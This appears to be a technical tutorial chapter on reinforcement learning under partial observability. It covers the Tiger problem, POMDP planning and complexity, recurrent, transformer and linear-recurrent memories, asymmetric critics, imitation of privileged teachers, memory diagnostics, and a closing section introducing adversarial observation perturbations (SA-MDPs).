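If the agent assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, this tree has an expected value of 3.72. Opening the right door immediately and then listening has an expected value of −7.5.

There are 3 × 3² = 27 two-step trees, because each combines one of three actions with one of three subtrees for each of two growls. Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five are needed, and all five begin by listening. Opening a door first is never better, because the game then resets and leaves the agent one step in which it can do nothing useful. Discarding the other 22 trees leaves 3 × 5² = 75 candidates for the next round instead of 3 × 27² = 2,187. The number of candidates still grows exponentially with the number of observations. With ten possible observations, five useful trees would give 29 million candidates.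 Kaelbling and colleagues' witness algorithm avoids listing them all. It searches for a belief at which the current trees give too low a value, adds the best tree for that belief, and stops when no such belief remains.

Over an infinite horizon with discounting, the value function is still convex but may have infinitely many segments. The Tiger problem's solution needs only finitely many, and the agent can follow it by counting growls instead of calculating a belief. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a longer count, because it must wait until it has heard five more growls from one side than the other.

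### Planning at sampled beliefs

Exact value iteration also computes values for beliefs that the agent will never hold. Point-based planning instead works with a finite sample of beliefs, usually ones reached in simulated runs, and keeps only the best vector at each, so every round ends with at most one vector per sampled belief. Each vector is the value of a plan that the agent could carry out, so the method does not overestimate the value, but it can miss good plans if the sample is poor. In the Tiger problem, a sample of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85 produces an agent that listens forever, because opening a door is worse than listening at all three beliefs and the planner never stores a vector for it. Adding 0.03 and 0.97 to the sample fixes this.

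In large problems, even storing the belief can take too much memory, because it has one entry for every state. A particle filter represents the belief with a fixed number of sample states, called particles. The prediction step simulates the chosen action from each particle. The correction step weights each particle by O(o | s′) and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. The memory and computation needed depend on the number of particles, not the number of states. A planner can start its simulations from the same particles, so that it searches only from the current belief.

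A particle filter can lose unlikely states from its sample. With 100 particles and four growls in a row from the left, the correct probability that the tiger is on the right is about 0.001, or a tenth of a particle, so the sample probably has no particle with the tiger on the right. If it has none, later growls from the right cannot bring one back, because listening never moves the tiger. Practical filters therefore use many particles or add a few random ones at each step.

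### How hard the general problem is

These approximations come without a general guarantee of good results in reasonable time, and there are strong reasons to think that no method could offer one. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy for a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when the state is hidden, even if the agent knows the model. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists expect such problems to need more than polynomial time. The same task takes polynomial time if the state is visible. If the agent receives no observations, the task is NP-complete, which is probably easier than PSPACE-complete, because a plan is then a single list of actions. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even with unlimited time to prepare,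 the agent most likely could not choose its optimal actions efficiently as it went along.

Later work showed that even finding a policy whose value is within a fixed distance of the optimum is PSPACE-hard, as Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) recount in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*.

For infinite horizons, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved the still stronger result that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy achieves more than a given value. This holds for total reward, discounted or not, and for average reward per step. With discounting, it rules out only an exact answer. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.95, everything after step 149 changes the return by less than 0.01, so a planner can stop there and still come close to the optimum. Without discounting there is no such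 cut-off, and *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) extends the impossibility to approximate answers for that case only.

An agent that does not know the model faces a separate difficulty, which unlimited computing power would not solve. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a combination lock. The hidden state is either good or bad. At each step, only one action keeps a good state good, and a bad state stays bad. The agent receives the same observation throughout and gets a reward of 1 at the end only if the state is still good. Planning is trivial once the agent knows the combination, but finding it can take many episodes. With four actions and ten choices there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, and a failed episode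 rules out just one, so the agent needs about half a million episodes on average. If it could see when the state turned bad, 31 episodes would always be enough, because it could find the correct actions one at a time.

### When observations are informative

The observations in the lock carry no information about the state until the end. Golowich and colleagues asked what becomes possible when every observation carries some. Their condition, called observability, compares any two beliefs b and b′ with the distributions over observations, Ob and Ob′, that they predict. For some constant κ > 0, it requires

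‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ κ‖b − b′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Beliefs that are far apart must therefore predict noticeably different observations. For the growls in the Tiger problem, κ = 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. The condition places no restriction on the transitions, which a builder often cannot change, whereas adding or improving sensors can raise κ.

Golowich and colleagues proved that planning remains hard if the condition requires only that any two states look different. Such a condition can hold even when κ = 0. Suppose there are four states and four observations. The first state produces observation 1 or 2, the second 3 or 4, the third 1 or 3, and the fourth 2 or 4, always with equal probability. Every pair of states is easy to tell apart after a few observations. But a belief split evenly between the first two states gives all four observations equal probability, and so does a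 belief split evenly between the last two, so κ = 0.

Under observability, a filter that starts from a uniform belief soon corrects its initial error. With S states, the expected distance between its belief and the correct one after t steps is at most S(1 − κ⁴)ᵗ. If the agent in the Tiger problem only listened, this bound would be below 0.01 after 20 growls. A planner can therefore ignore all but the recent history, and the resulting algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which means that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. This is a large improvement in theory, but the running time can still be impractical. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. Golowich and colleagues also showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm exists. *Learning in Observable POMDPs,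 without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extended the result from planning to learning an unknown model, again in quasipolynomial time.

Liu and colleagues use a similar condition to bound the number of episodes needed for learning. They call a POMDP weakly revealing if the smallest singular value of its observation matrix is at least α > 0, so that ‖Ox‖₂ ≥ α‖x‖₂ for every vector x. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, acts on the one with the highest predicted return, and then drops models that no longer fit once new data arrive. The number of episodes it needs grows polynomially with the problem's size and 1/α.

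A little information helps so much in the combination lock because the agent can repeat the same opening moves and average out the noise. Suppose each observation now identifies the current state correctly 60% of the time, so α = 0.2. Trying each of the four actions 200 times at each of the ten steps takes 8,000 episodes and is enough to tell 60% from 40% reliably.

Liu and colleagues also allow the information to be spread over the next m observations. This covers problems with more states than observations, such as Pong played from single frames. The number of episodes needed then grows exponentially with m, which they prove is unavoidable. Their algorithm remains impractical to run because it has to solve hard planning problems.

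The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learning theory still concentrates on special classes of POMDP in which observations contain enough information to recover or approximate a compact hidden state. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) examines one such class, in which each state must have some chance of producing an observation that uniquely identifies it.

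*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) proposes a condition weaker than observability. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state. The four-state example with κ = 0 is ½-decodable, since each observation leaves only two possible states. Over enough steps, the guess is almost certain to have been right at least once. Which step that was is unknown, but the planner can keep a probability for each possible step, and this is enough for planning in quasipolynomial time when ρ is fixed. Computing the best ρ takes polynomial time, whereas finding the best κ is NP-hard.

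A decodable problem can still be hard to learn. The original combination lock has only two possible states at each step, so a random guess between them is correct half the time and ρ = ½, but an agent without the combination needs half a million episodes.

### When the sensor model is wrong

All of these planning methods assume that O describes the real sensor accurately. Suppose the agent in the Tiger problem believes listening is right 85% of the time, but the true figure is 65%. After two growls from the left, it calculates a probability of 0.970 that the tiger is on the left and expects a reward of 6.7 from opening the right door. The correct probability is 0.65²/(0.65² + 0.35²) = 0.775, and the true expected reward is −14.7. If the game ends when the agent opens a door, an agent that listens until one side leads by two growls expects a total reward of 4.0, including the penalty for listening,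 but its true expected total is −18.4.

The same thing happens if the 85% is correct but the errors are not independent. If an echo in the room misplaces every growl in 15% of rounds, a second growl always agrees with the first and adds no information. The agent still raises its belief from 0.85 to 0.970 and opens a door with an expected reward of −6.5. Too much confidence in the sensor can also make the update undefined. If the model sets hearing accuracy to 100%, a growl from the left followed by one from the right has probability zero, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

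Filter stability means that new observations gradually correct a wrong starting belief, but it offers limited protection against a wrong sensor model, which distorts every correction. Inspecting the belief won't reveal the error either, because its entries add up to 1 under any model.

A builder can detect the fault by comparing the agent's predictions with its observations. With 85% accuracy, two growls in the same round should agree 74.5% of the time, and with 65% accuracy only 54.5%. Over 100 pairs the gap is more than four standard deviations, so a builder who logs how often the growls agree would soon notice it. This check works for a sensor that is consistently inaccurate, but an attacker can choose when to falsify growls.

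### Predictions in place of hidden states

Predictive state representations describe the agent's situation by the probabilities of future observations instead of by hidden states. The agent can compare these probabilities with what it later observes. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of receiving those observations if the agent takes those actions. If the predictions for a small set of core tests determine the predictions for all other tests, the core predictions can replace the belief. A POMDP with n states never needs more than n core tests.

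In the Tiger problem, let q be the probability that the next growl comes from the left. The probability that the next two both come from the left is q − 0.1275, because a growl from the left followed by one from the right always has probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. After hearing a growl from the left, the agent therefore updates its prediction to

q′ = (q − 0.1275) / q,

and after one from the right to q′ = 0.1275/(1 − q). Starting from 0.5, a growl from the left raises q to 0.745 and a second raises it to 0.829. The expected reward for opening the right door is also a linear function of q, about 157.1q − 123.6, which gives the same 6.7 as before.

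The tiger's position does not appear in these formulas, and a builder can estimate the constants by counting growls and rewards. If hearing were only 65% accurate, the count would give 0.2275 instead of 0.1275, and the builder would not need to know that accuracy.

The same idea underlies the results on informative observations. Liu and colleagues use matrices in their proofs that update predictions of observations directly. *GEC* (2022), which develops a general theory of learning to make decisions, uses sequences of the next m observations and the actions between them as core tests for weakly revealing POMDPs. Such tests are useful only if the agent can learn to predict them from a reasonable amount of experience. In the original combination lock, the only informative test is to enter the rest of the combination and see whether the reward arrives, so the agent would still have to find the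 combination first.

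## Learning a memory when the model is unknown

Most builders do not know T and O, so their agents cannot calculate a belief. An agent can instead learn a memory, a function that combines the old memory, the last action and the new observation into a new memory:

mₜ = μ(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

A learned memory's update has the same form as a belief update. But unlike a belief, which keeps everything relevant in the history, a learned memory keeps only what helped raise the return during training. The main kinds of memory differ in what they store and how they fail.

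| Memory | What the agent keeps | Storage as an episode grows | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked frames | The last k observations, unchanged | Fixed, proportional to k | Anything older than k steps is lost |
| Recurrent network | One vector, rewritten at every step | Fixed | Old information fades, or training never links it to the reward |
| Transformer | A record of each step in a window | Grows until the window is full | Loses what leaves the window, and may fail on episodes longer than those in training |
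| Linear recurrent or state-space model | One vector that decays at learned rates | Fixed | In its basic form, cannot hold one item and ignore the rest |

### Stacking recent frames

Stacking recent frames is the simplest form of memory because it leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. DQN combines its last four frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 pixels, into one input of 28,224 numbers. Hausknecht and Stone examined a ten-frame version trained to play Pong. Most first-layer filters responded only to the paddle, some second-layer filters responded to a ball moving in a particular direction, and nearly all third-layer filters responded to the ball and paddle together, for example when the ball bounced. The network had learned to detect velocity from the differences between frames.

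An agent cannot use observations older than its window. In a T-Maze with ten corridor squares, an agent at the junction needs a window of 12 frames to see the colour of the first square. With 11, it does no better than an agent without memory. Lengthening the window to be safe gives the network more input to process, most of it irrelevant.

A stack of screens also leaves out the agent's actions. In Battleship, knowing that the last shot hit is useless to an agent with no record of where it fired. Tao and colleagues therefore add the last action to the observation for all their agents with memory.

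### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network stores a vector h of fixed size, its hidden state, and rewrites it at every step. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, does this in four lines:

zₜ = σ(W_z oₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)

rₜ = σ(W_r oₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r)

h̃ₜ = tanh(W oₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ.

The function σ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1, tanh to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the matrices W and U and the vectors b. The vector h̃ is a candidate for the new memory. The reset gate r controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate, and the update gate z controls how much of the old memory the candidate replaces.

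Suppose one entry of h is set to 1 when the first square of T-Maze is blue, and its candidate value is 0 in the corridor. If the gate z stays at 0.1, the entry shrinks to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, after 100 squares. If z stays at 0.001, the entry is still about 0.90. The network therefore has to learn to open the gate at the coloured square and keep it almost shut afterwards.

A recurrent network learns what to remember by backpropagation through time, which runs the network over a stretch of an episode and then works backwards to find how each weight affected the result. Hausknecht and Stone used stretches of ten steps, each starting at a random point in an episode with the hidden state set to zero. They note that this makes longer dependencies harder to learn. Replaying episodes from the start preserves the hidden state, but successive training examples are then closely related, which can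 make Q-learning unstable. They found that both methods worked about equally well.

### The flickering-Atari experiment

Hausknecht and Stone (2015) ran an early test of recurrence against frame stacking in Atari games. Four frames seemed to reveal everything in the standard games, so they created Flickering Pong, which blanks each screen with probability ½. Showing the ball's velocity takes at least two visible screens, and a stack of four frames contains fewer than two with probability 5/16. With ten frames, that probability falls to about 1%.

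DQN received ten stacked frames, while the recurrent agent, DRQN, received one frame at a time. DRQN replaced DQN's first fully connected layer with a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, an older gated design similar to the GRU. Training the LSTM over ten steps let both agents draw on the same ten screens. DRQN coped better with flickering Pong, and some units in its LSTM responded to events that no single frame shows, such as the ball bouncing off a wall.

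The advantage did not extend to other games in general. Hausknecht and Stone compared DRQN with their own DQN on nine standard games and found only two statistically significant differences. DRQN scored higher in Frostbite (2,875 to 519) and lower in Beam Rider (3,269 to 6,923). They concluded that recurrence gives no systematic advantage in learning to play. They did find a benefit when agents trained on the normal games were tested on flickering versions. Both agents scored much lower, but DRQN kept a larger share of its score at every level of flicker.

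For several years afterwards, researchers often found that recurrent agents did worse than algorithms designed for particular kinds of POMDP. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, traced much of this gap to poor implementation. "Model-free" means the agent learns a policy or values directly, without learning to predict its environment. With careful choices of architecture and settings, their recurrent agent learned faster and reached higher returns than the specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments from six earlier papers.

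This made a tuned recurrent agent the standard to beat, but it was not strong evidence about long memory. Tao and colleagues point out that much of the field's testing, including Ni and colleagues' own, relied on robots with hidden positions or velocities. When only velocities are hidden, an agent can recover them from the last few positions.

### Transformers and the reach of memory

A transformer keeps a record of each past step and looks up the relevant ones when it acts. Each record i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the current step produces a query q. The network gives record i the weight

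wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors, and then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. If 100 records all have the same score, each gets a weight of 0.01. If the coloured square's score is 5 higher than the other 99, its weight is 0.60, and if it is 10 higher, its weight is over 0.99. The colour does not fade with distance, because the network does not rewrite it at every step.

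A transformer that keeps its full history needs more storage at every step. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) calculate that a three-layer transformer needs another 6 KB per step, or about 5 GB a day on a robot that acts ten times a second. A fixed window limits the storage but, like stacking, discards anything older than the window. Transformer-XL extends the window by keeping the network's internal results from earlier parts of the episode.

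A long memory does not solve every long task. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) separates remembering from credit assignment, working out which earlier action led to a reward. In T-Maze, the agent must remember the colour for the whole corridor, but its turn at the junction earns a reward at once, so the task requires long memory and only short credit assignment. If an agent must instead pick up a key at the start to open a door 200 steps later, and the key stays visible in its hand, it needs no memory but must learn that an action 200 steps ago earned the reward. A version of T-Maze where the agent must first make a detour to read the colour requires both long memory and long credit assignment.

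*Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) summarises the 2023 finding this way: transformers can remember well but do not correctly assign credit to past actions. A longer window is therefore unlikely to help an agent that never picks up the key. With γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away is discounted to 0.13 of its value whatever the agent remembers, so changing the discount factor or rewarding intermediate steps is more likely to help.

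### Linear recurrent and state-space models

The linear recurrent unit (LRU) removes the gates from the recurrent update:

hₜ = Λhₜ₋₁ + Boₜ.

Λ is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers, so each entry of h shrinks by a fixed factor at every step and may also rotate. After 500 steps, an entry with a factor of 0.99 retains 0.7% of an input, and one with a factor of 0.999 retains 61%. State-space models, which originated in control engineering, use the same kind of linear update.

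Linearity speeds up training because two updates in a row are equivalent to one update with Λ² in place of Λ. A computer can therefore combine steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and process 1,024 steps in about ten rounds, while a GRU has to process them one at a time. However, the LRU's decay rates do not depend on the input, so it cannot close a gate after an important input. The trainable layers around it can only transform what it has kept. Some newer designs make the decay depend on the input.

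*Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) reports results consistent with this difference on the medium versions of two POPGym tasks, in which the agent sees a series of cards. In RepeatPrevious, the agent must name the card it saw a fixed number of steps ago, and the LRU scored 1.00 while the GRU scored −0.39. In RepeatFirst, it must keep naming the first card, and the GRU scored 0.66 while the LRU scored −0.50, the same as an agent without memory. All scores are averages over ten seeds. The better choice of network may therefore depend on whether the task requires a moving record of recent events or the memory of one old event.

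### How the memories compare

Tao and colleagues trained every agent in their benchmark, POBAX, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. They tested a GRU, Transformer-XL, and a GRU trained with an added penalty on the lambda-discrepancy, so that the earlier test becomes a training signal. Over 30 seeds, all three did better than the memoryless agent and worse than the agent with more information, but Tao and colleagues do not rank them.

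Separate tuning mattered here too: in Battleship, the best learning rate for the GRU was 100 times the best rate for Transformer-XL.

Unequal tuning complicates the results for a newer design that Bhethanabhotla and colleagues tested on seven of these tasks. Its hidden state consists of complex numbers, and at every step it multiplies the state by a unitary matrix, which rotates a vector without changing its length. This might help memory because repeated rotation does not shrink the state. For example, the vector (3, 4) still has length 5 after any number of ordinary rotations, whereas shrinking it by 1% a step would leave a length of 0.03 after 500 steps. The design does not preserve length perfectly, because each new observation adds to the state and a nonlinear function then adjusts it. The basic design also has no explicit way to forget.

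In the smaller RockSample task, this memory reached about twice the return of the GRU, which levelled off near 12. It also did far better than the GRU in Crafter without the inventory. In a T-Maze with 75 corridor squares, where a memory that preserves information should have the clearest advantage, it only matched the GRU. One variant, whose rotation depends on the observation, did best on the velocity-only Walker but failed to learn Crafter.

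Each result averages only five seeds. For most tasks, Bhethanabhotla and colleagues tuned their own networks but took the baselines' settings from POBAX. They also could not reproduce the POBAX paper's results on Crafter, the task with their largest gain. The RockSample result is a good reason to try the method on tasks that require combining many noisy readings, but it does not show that complex numbers are generally better.

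### Episodes longer than those in training

Memories that perform alike in training can differ greatly when the agent keeps running. Wang, Xue and colleagues tested this with Recurrent Summary Memory, which combines a short window with a recurrent summary. A transformer attends directly to a buffer of up to 32 recent steps. When the buffer is full, the network computes a new summary of four vectors from the old summary and the buffer, then empties the buffer, so storage stays fixed.

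In one of their tasks, Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly has to find a key and then a door in the same dark room. A good agent finds the key once and goes straight to it afterwards. Training episodes lasted 500 steps. The researchers then fixed the weights and let the agents run for 4,000 steps, either in one room or with a new room every 500 steps.

| Memory | Storage after 4,000 steps | Doors in 500 steps, as trained | Doors in the last 500 of 4,000 steps | Doors per later room when rooms change |
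|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent summary | 249.9 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 9.4 |
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 1.6 |
| Full-history transformer | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Transformer with a 40-step window | 246.1 KB | 24.1 | 4.9 | Not reported |
| 32-step buffer without a summary | 249.9 KB | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

At the training length, the summary, the GRU and the full-history transformer performed too similarly to rank. Over the longer run, the transformer fell behind. In a second task, a maze that stayed the same throughout, it reached 0.8 goals in the last 500 steps, compared with 26.6 for the summary and 19.1 for the GRU. This may be partly because it was trained only on histories of up to 500 steps. Too much old history does not fully explain the drop, since clearing the transformer's memory before each attempt did not prevent it.

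The GRU did well for its size, using about one eightieth of the summary's storage. But in the maze it did no better than the agent that kept only its 32-step buffer, which reached 19.2 goals. All these figures are from three training runs per design. The summary also learned more slowly than the other successful memories in Key-to-Door, and after a change of room it recovered in only about a third of cases. The summary's storage is fixed only during use, because training still processes whole episodes.

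### Memory without training

Wang, He and Jin asked whether a recurrent network needs to be trained. They gave GRUs and LRUs fixed random weights and trained only the layers around them: a mixing layer after each recurrent unit, the layers that turn the memory into actions or values, and an image network if the observations were pictures.

This can work because a random recurrent network still leaves a trace of past inputs in its hidden state. Suppose that both gates of one GRU unit stay at ½ and its candidate is tanh(oₜ). Its memory is then

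½ tanh(oₜ) + ¼ tanh(oₜ₋₁) + ⅛ tanh(oₜ₋₂) + …

A trained readout can recover recent inputs from this sum much as one reads the digits of a binary number. But an input from ten steps ago has a weight of only 1/2,048, so remembering inputs for longer requires some units that decay more slowly.

The researchers first tested recall of a single bit over delays that doubled from one test to the next. With five seeds, the frozen GRU succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps, the same as the trained GRU. The frozen LRU managed 256 steps and the trained LRU 512. Broader tests gave these average returns:

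| Tasks | Seeds | GRU: frozen / trained | LRU: frozen / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 POPGym settings | 10 | 0.386 / 0.435 | 0.464 / 0.458 |
| 7 simulated-robot settings with positions or velocities hidden | 10 | 772.9 / 842.8 | 791.8 / 831.9 |
| 4 games played from images | 5 | 0.643 / 0.676 | 0.694 / 0.624 |

Freezing cut the number of trained parameters by 47% to 70%, depending on the network and algorithm. The LRU with PPO still had 53% left to train, so the abstract's claim of "less than half" does not hold in every case. The total number of parameters stays the same, so a frozen network needs as much storage and computation in use as a fully trained one.

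The frozen LRU's small lead in POPGym means little. In 7 of the 18 settings, the trained LRU scored within 0.03 of the agent without memory, so those settings provide almost no evidence about whether training a memory helps. Most of the frozen LRU's advantage comes from the medium version of RepeatFirst, where it scored −0.18 and the trained LRU scored −0.50, but the frozen runs had a spread of 0.38. The frozen and trained networks also used different learning rates.

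Freezing the memory lowered scores in some tasks. The GRU's score fell from 1.00 to 0.70 in the hardest version of balancing a pole without seeing velocities, and the LRU's fell from −0.23 to −0.40 in the hardest version of RepeatPrevious. Wang, He and Jin also cite an earlier study in which frozen recurrent agents failed at counting and at accumulating evidence. Freezing the mixing layers at random values as well lowered the LRU's POPGym average from 0.464 to 0.392. A frozen network is therefore most useful as a low-compute baseline for measuring the benefit of training the memory.

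### Letting the critic see the state

Many agents learn in a simulator, where the full state is available, and then act on observations alone. Training can use the state as long as the final policy does not depend on it.

Actor-critic algorithms such as PPO make it easy to use the hidden state during training. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the expected return. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic estimated. Only the actor is used after training, so the critic can receive the hidden state. This is called an asymmetric actor-critic.

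Giving the critic the hidden state reduces the effect of luck on training. In the one-round Tiger problem, the best policy is to listen until the growls from one side lead by three and then open the other door, but this still meets the tiger about once in 183 rounds. A critic that receives only the history cannot predict which round that will be, so a sound decision occasionally gets a much worse result than the critic predicted. If the critic also receives the tiger's location, it predicts the −100, and training does not count the loss against the decision.

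The critic still needs the history as well as the state. Suppose its only input is the state, and training scores each action by its reward plus the critic's value for the next state. The best policy earns 5.2 on average. Listening does not move the tiger, so the critic assigns the same value, 5.2, before and after every growl. At a lead of two growls, listening again therefore scores −1 + 5.2 = 4.2, less than the 6.7 for opening the door. Training pushes the actor to open too early, which lowers its average return to 4.0.

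The correct value of listening again at that point is 7.84. A critic with both inputs can learn it, because it gives 8.56 if the tiger is on the side with more growls and −15.04 if it is on the other, and the average weighted by the probabilities of the two cases is 7.84. In general, averaging a value for history and state over the belief gives the correct value for the history:

V(h) = Σₛ b(s)V(h, s).

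A state-only critic causes no such bias if training evaluates each action by the complete return that followed it. The critic's value is then only a baseline subtracted from the return. Because the baseline does not depend on the chosen action, subtracting it does not change the average policy update. But PPO usually combines actual rewards with the critic's estimates, so giving the critic both inputs is safer.

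### Copying a teacher that sees the state

Another method trains a teacher on the full state and then trains a student to imitate it from observations. The student acts in the simulator, the teacher supplies the action it would take in each state, and the student learns to predict that action from its own history. Because the student chooses the actions, it learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to.

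In the combination lock described earlier, a teacher that sees the state needs at most 31 episodes, compared with about half a million for an agent that cannot see it. The student can then copy the ten moves, because it only has to know which step it has reached.

The same method fails in the Tiger problem. The teacher sees the tiger, so it never listens and opens the safe door at once, for a reward of 10. The student has heard nothing when it must act. The teacher opens the left door in half of the training examples and the right door in the other half, so the student learns to open a door at random. Its expected reward is −45, although it could earn 5.2 by listening first.

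More data cannot fix this. A student that minimises its prediction error learns to choose each action with the probability

π(a | h) = Σₛ b(s) π_teacher(a | s),

which averages the teacher's choices over the belief. If the teacher never listens in any state, the average for listening is zero. Averaging is also a poor way to choose between doors. If someone made the student listen until it had heard two growls from the left, it would open the right door with probability 0.970 and the left with probability 0.030. That earns 3.6 on average, whereas always opening the right door earns 6.7.

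A simple bound shows when copying is safe. Suppose that over T steps the student's action differs from the teacher's with probability at most ε per step, and that taking one wrong action and then following the teacher lowers the expected return by at most C. The student's expected return is then at most εTC below the teacher's. If the last few frames reveal a robot's joint velocities almost exactly, ε can be very small. In the Tiger problem, the student acts once, ε = ½ and C = 110, so the bound is 55, which is exactly the gap between the teacher's return of 10 and the student's −45.

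Informative sensors do not guarantee a small ε. Growls satisfy the observability condition of Golowich and colleagues and the decodability condition of Dobson and colleagues. These conditions help a planner that can choose to listen, but the student copies a teacher that acts before any growl. Imitation depends on how certain the student's belief is when the teacher acts.

### Remedies for a teacher that knows too much

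One remedy is to train the student on reward while using the teacher as guidance. Suppose the student loses c points in training each time its action differs from the teacher's. In the one-round Tiger problem, the best policy under this penalty still waits for a lead of three growls if c is below about 0.76. It waits for a lead of two if c is between about 0.76 and 7.3, listens only once if c is between about 7.3 and 58, and opens a door at random if c is higher. The penalty can speed up early learning, but it has to shrink towards zero. The student must also keep trying actions that the teacher never takes, such as listening, to learn their value.

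Another approach is to imitate a teacher that acts on the belief. Whoever wrote the simulator may know T and O, and a planner that uses them would listen until it was sure enough. The student can copy this teacher because the teacher's actions depend only on the history. But planning with beliefs may be too slow, especially in a large simulator.

The builder can also use the simulator's state as a label and train the network to predict it from the history. A separate policy then learns from reward, with this prediction as its input. If the network minimises the logarithmic loss, its best possible prediction is the belief. The agent doesn't imitate a teacher's actions, so this method doesn't discourage it from listening. However, predicting the whole state can waste capacity on irrelevant details, so it is better to predict only variables that affect the task.

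All these methods train the memory on the simulator's sensors. If the real sensors are less accurate, an agent in the Tiger problem opens a door too soon and incurs the heavy losses described earlier. If training varies the sensors' accuracy over a range that includes the real values, the agent can learn to allow for the difference.

### Recognising a faulty memory

A low return can mean that the memory is too short, has learned nothing or does not affect the agent's actions. Each fault needs a different fix, so it is worth testing for each one separately.

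If the memory is too short, performance depends on the age of the information. To test for this, the builder can place a cue at the start of an episode and double the delay before the agent needs it. In a task with two equally likely answers, success falls to about 50% once the delay exceeds what the memory can hold. Wang, Xue and colleagues found this in a T-Maze with a 128-square corridor, where the agent without a summary succeeded 51.4% of the time and all the other memories they list succeeded every time. In a card-counting task, the same agent answered 68.0% of all questions correctly but only 53.8% of those about cards that had left its buffer, so the average understated the problem. Tests should also run longer than the training episodes, because the best memories showed no clear difference in Key-to-Door at 500 steps.

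If training has not improved the memory, the agent does no better than one with a frozen random memory. That is fine if the random memory is good enough for the task. If both agents fail but another design succeeds, the task is solvable, and the builder should check the learning rate, the type of memory and the number of steps covered by backpropagation. In RepeatPrevious, for example, the LRU scored 1.00 while the trained GRU scored −0.39. Backpropagation through only ten steps gives the network no direct training signal from a reward that comes 50 steps after the cue.

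The builder can check whether the memory contains the hidden variable by training a linear model to predict it from the memory vector. Wang, Xue and colleagues recovered the card counts almost perfectly from their summary. If the model recovers the colour in T-Maze but the agent still turns at random, the memory contains the colour but the policy does not use it. If the model fails, the information may be missing or stored in a form that a linear model cannot decode.

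The most reliable way to check whether an agent uses its memory is to change that memory during an episode. In T-Maze, the builder can run one episode that starts on blue and another that starts on red, then swap their memory vectors halfway along the corridor. An agent that uses its memory will turn the wrong way in both episodes. When Wang, Xue and colleagues did something similar in Key-to-Door, the agent went first to where the key had been in the other room. A high attention weight is weaker evidence that the agent uses its memory, because the network may attend to a record that does not affect its action.

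Clearing the memory also shows whether the agent relies on it, but can exaggerate how much the memory helps. In the card-counting task, the agent whose summary was cleared performed much worse than the one trained without a summary from the start. The first agent had come to depend on its summary during training, while the second had learned to make the most of its buffer. Measuring what a memory adds to the return therefore requires training a separate agent without it.

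## Why acting on observations gives an attacker an opening

An agent chooses its action from the observation, but the environment responds according to the true state. Anyone who can change the observation can therefore make the agent take an action suited to a state other than the true one. In the earlier Pong example, the attacker changed only the ball's observed direction, and the agent still erred at every decisive step.

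### An attacker who chooses the observation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turned this situation into a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds one element to an MDP, the perturbation set B(s), which contains the observations the attacker may show when the true state is s. Each step goes as follows:

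1. The environment is in state s, which the attacker sees and the agent does not.
2. The attacker picks an observation o from B(s).
3. The agent takes action a with probability π(a | o).
4. The agent earns R(s, a), and the environment moves to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). Both depend on s, not on o.

Without the attacker, the agent would see the true state, so the model separates the harm done by the attack from the effects of ordinary partial observability. The set B(s) contains the states the attacker can show the agent when the true state is s. For a car that locates itself by GPS, B(s) might contain every position within five metres of the true one. If B(s) contains only s, the attacker can't change what the agent sees, and the model is an ordinary MDP.

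For a fixed memoryless policy, the return under the worst possible attack satisfies a version of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min_{o ∈ B(s)} Σₐ π(a | o) [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)].

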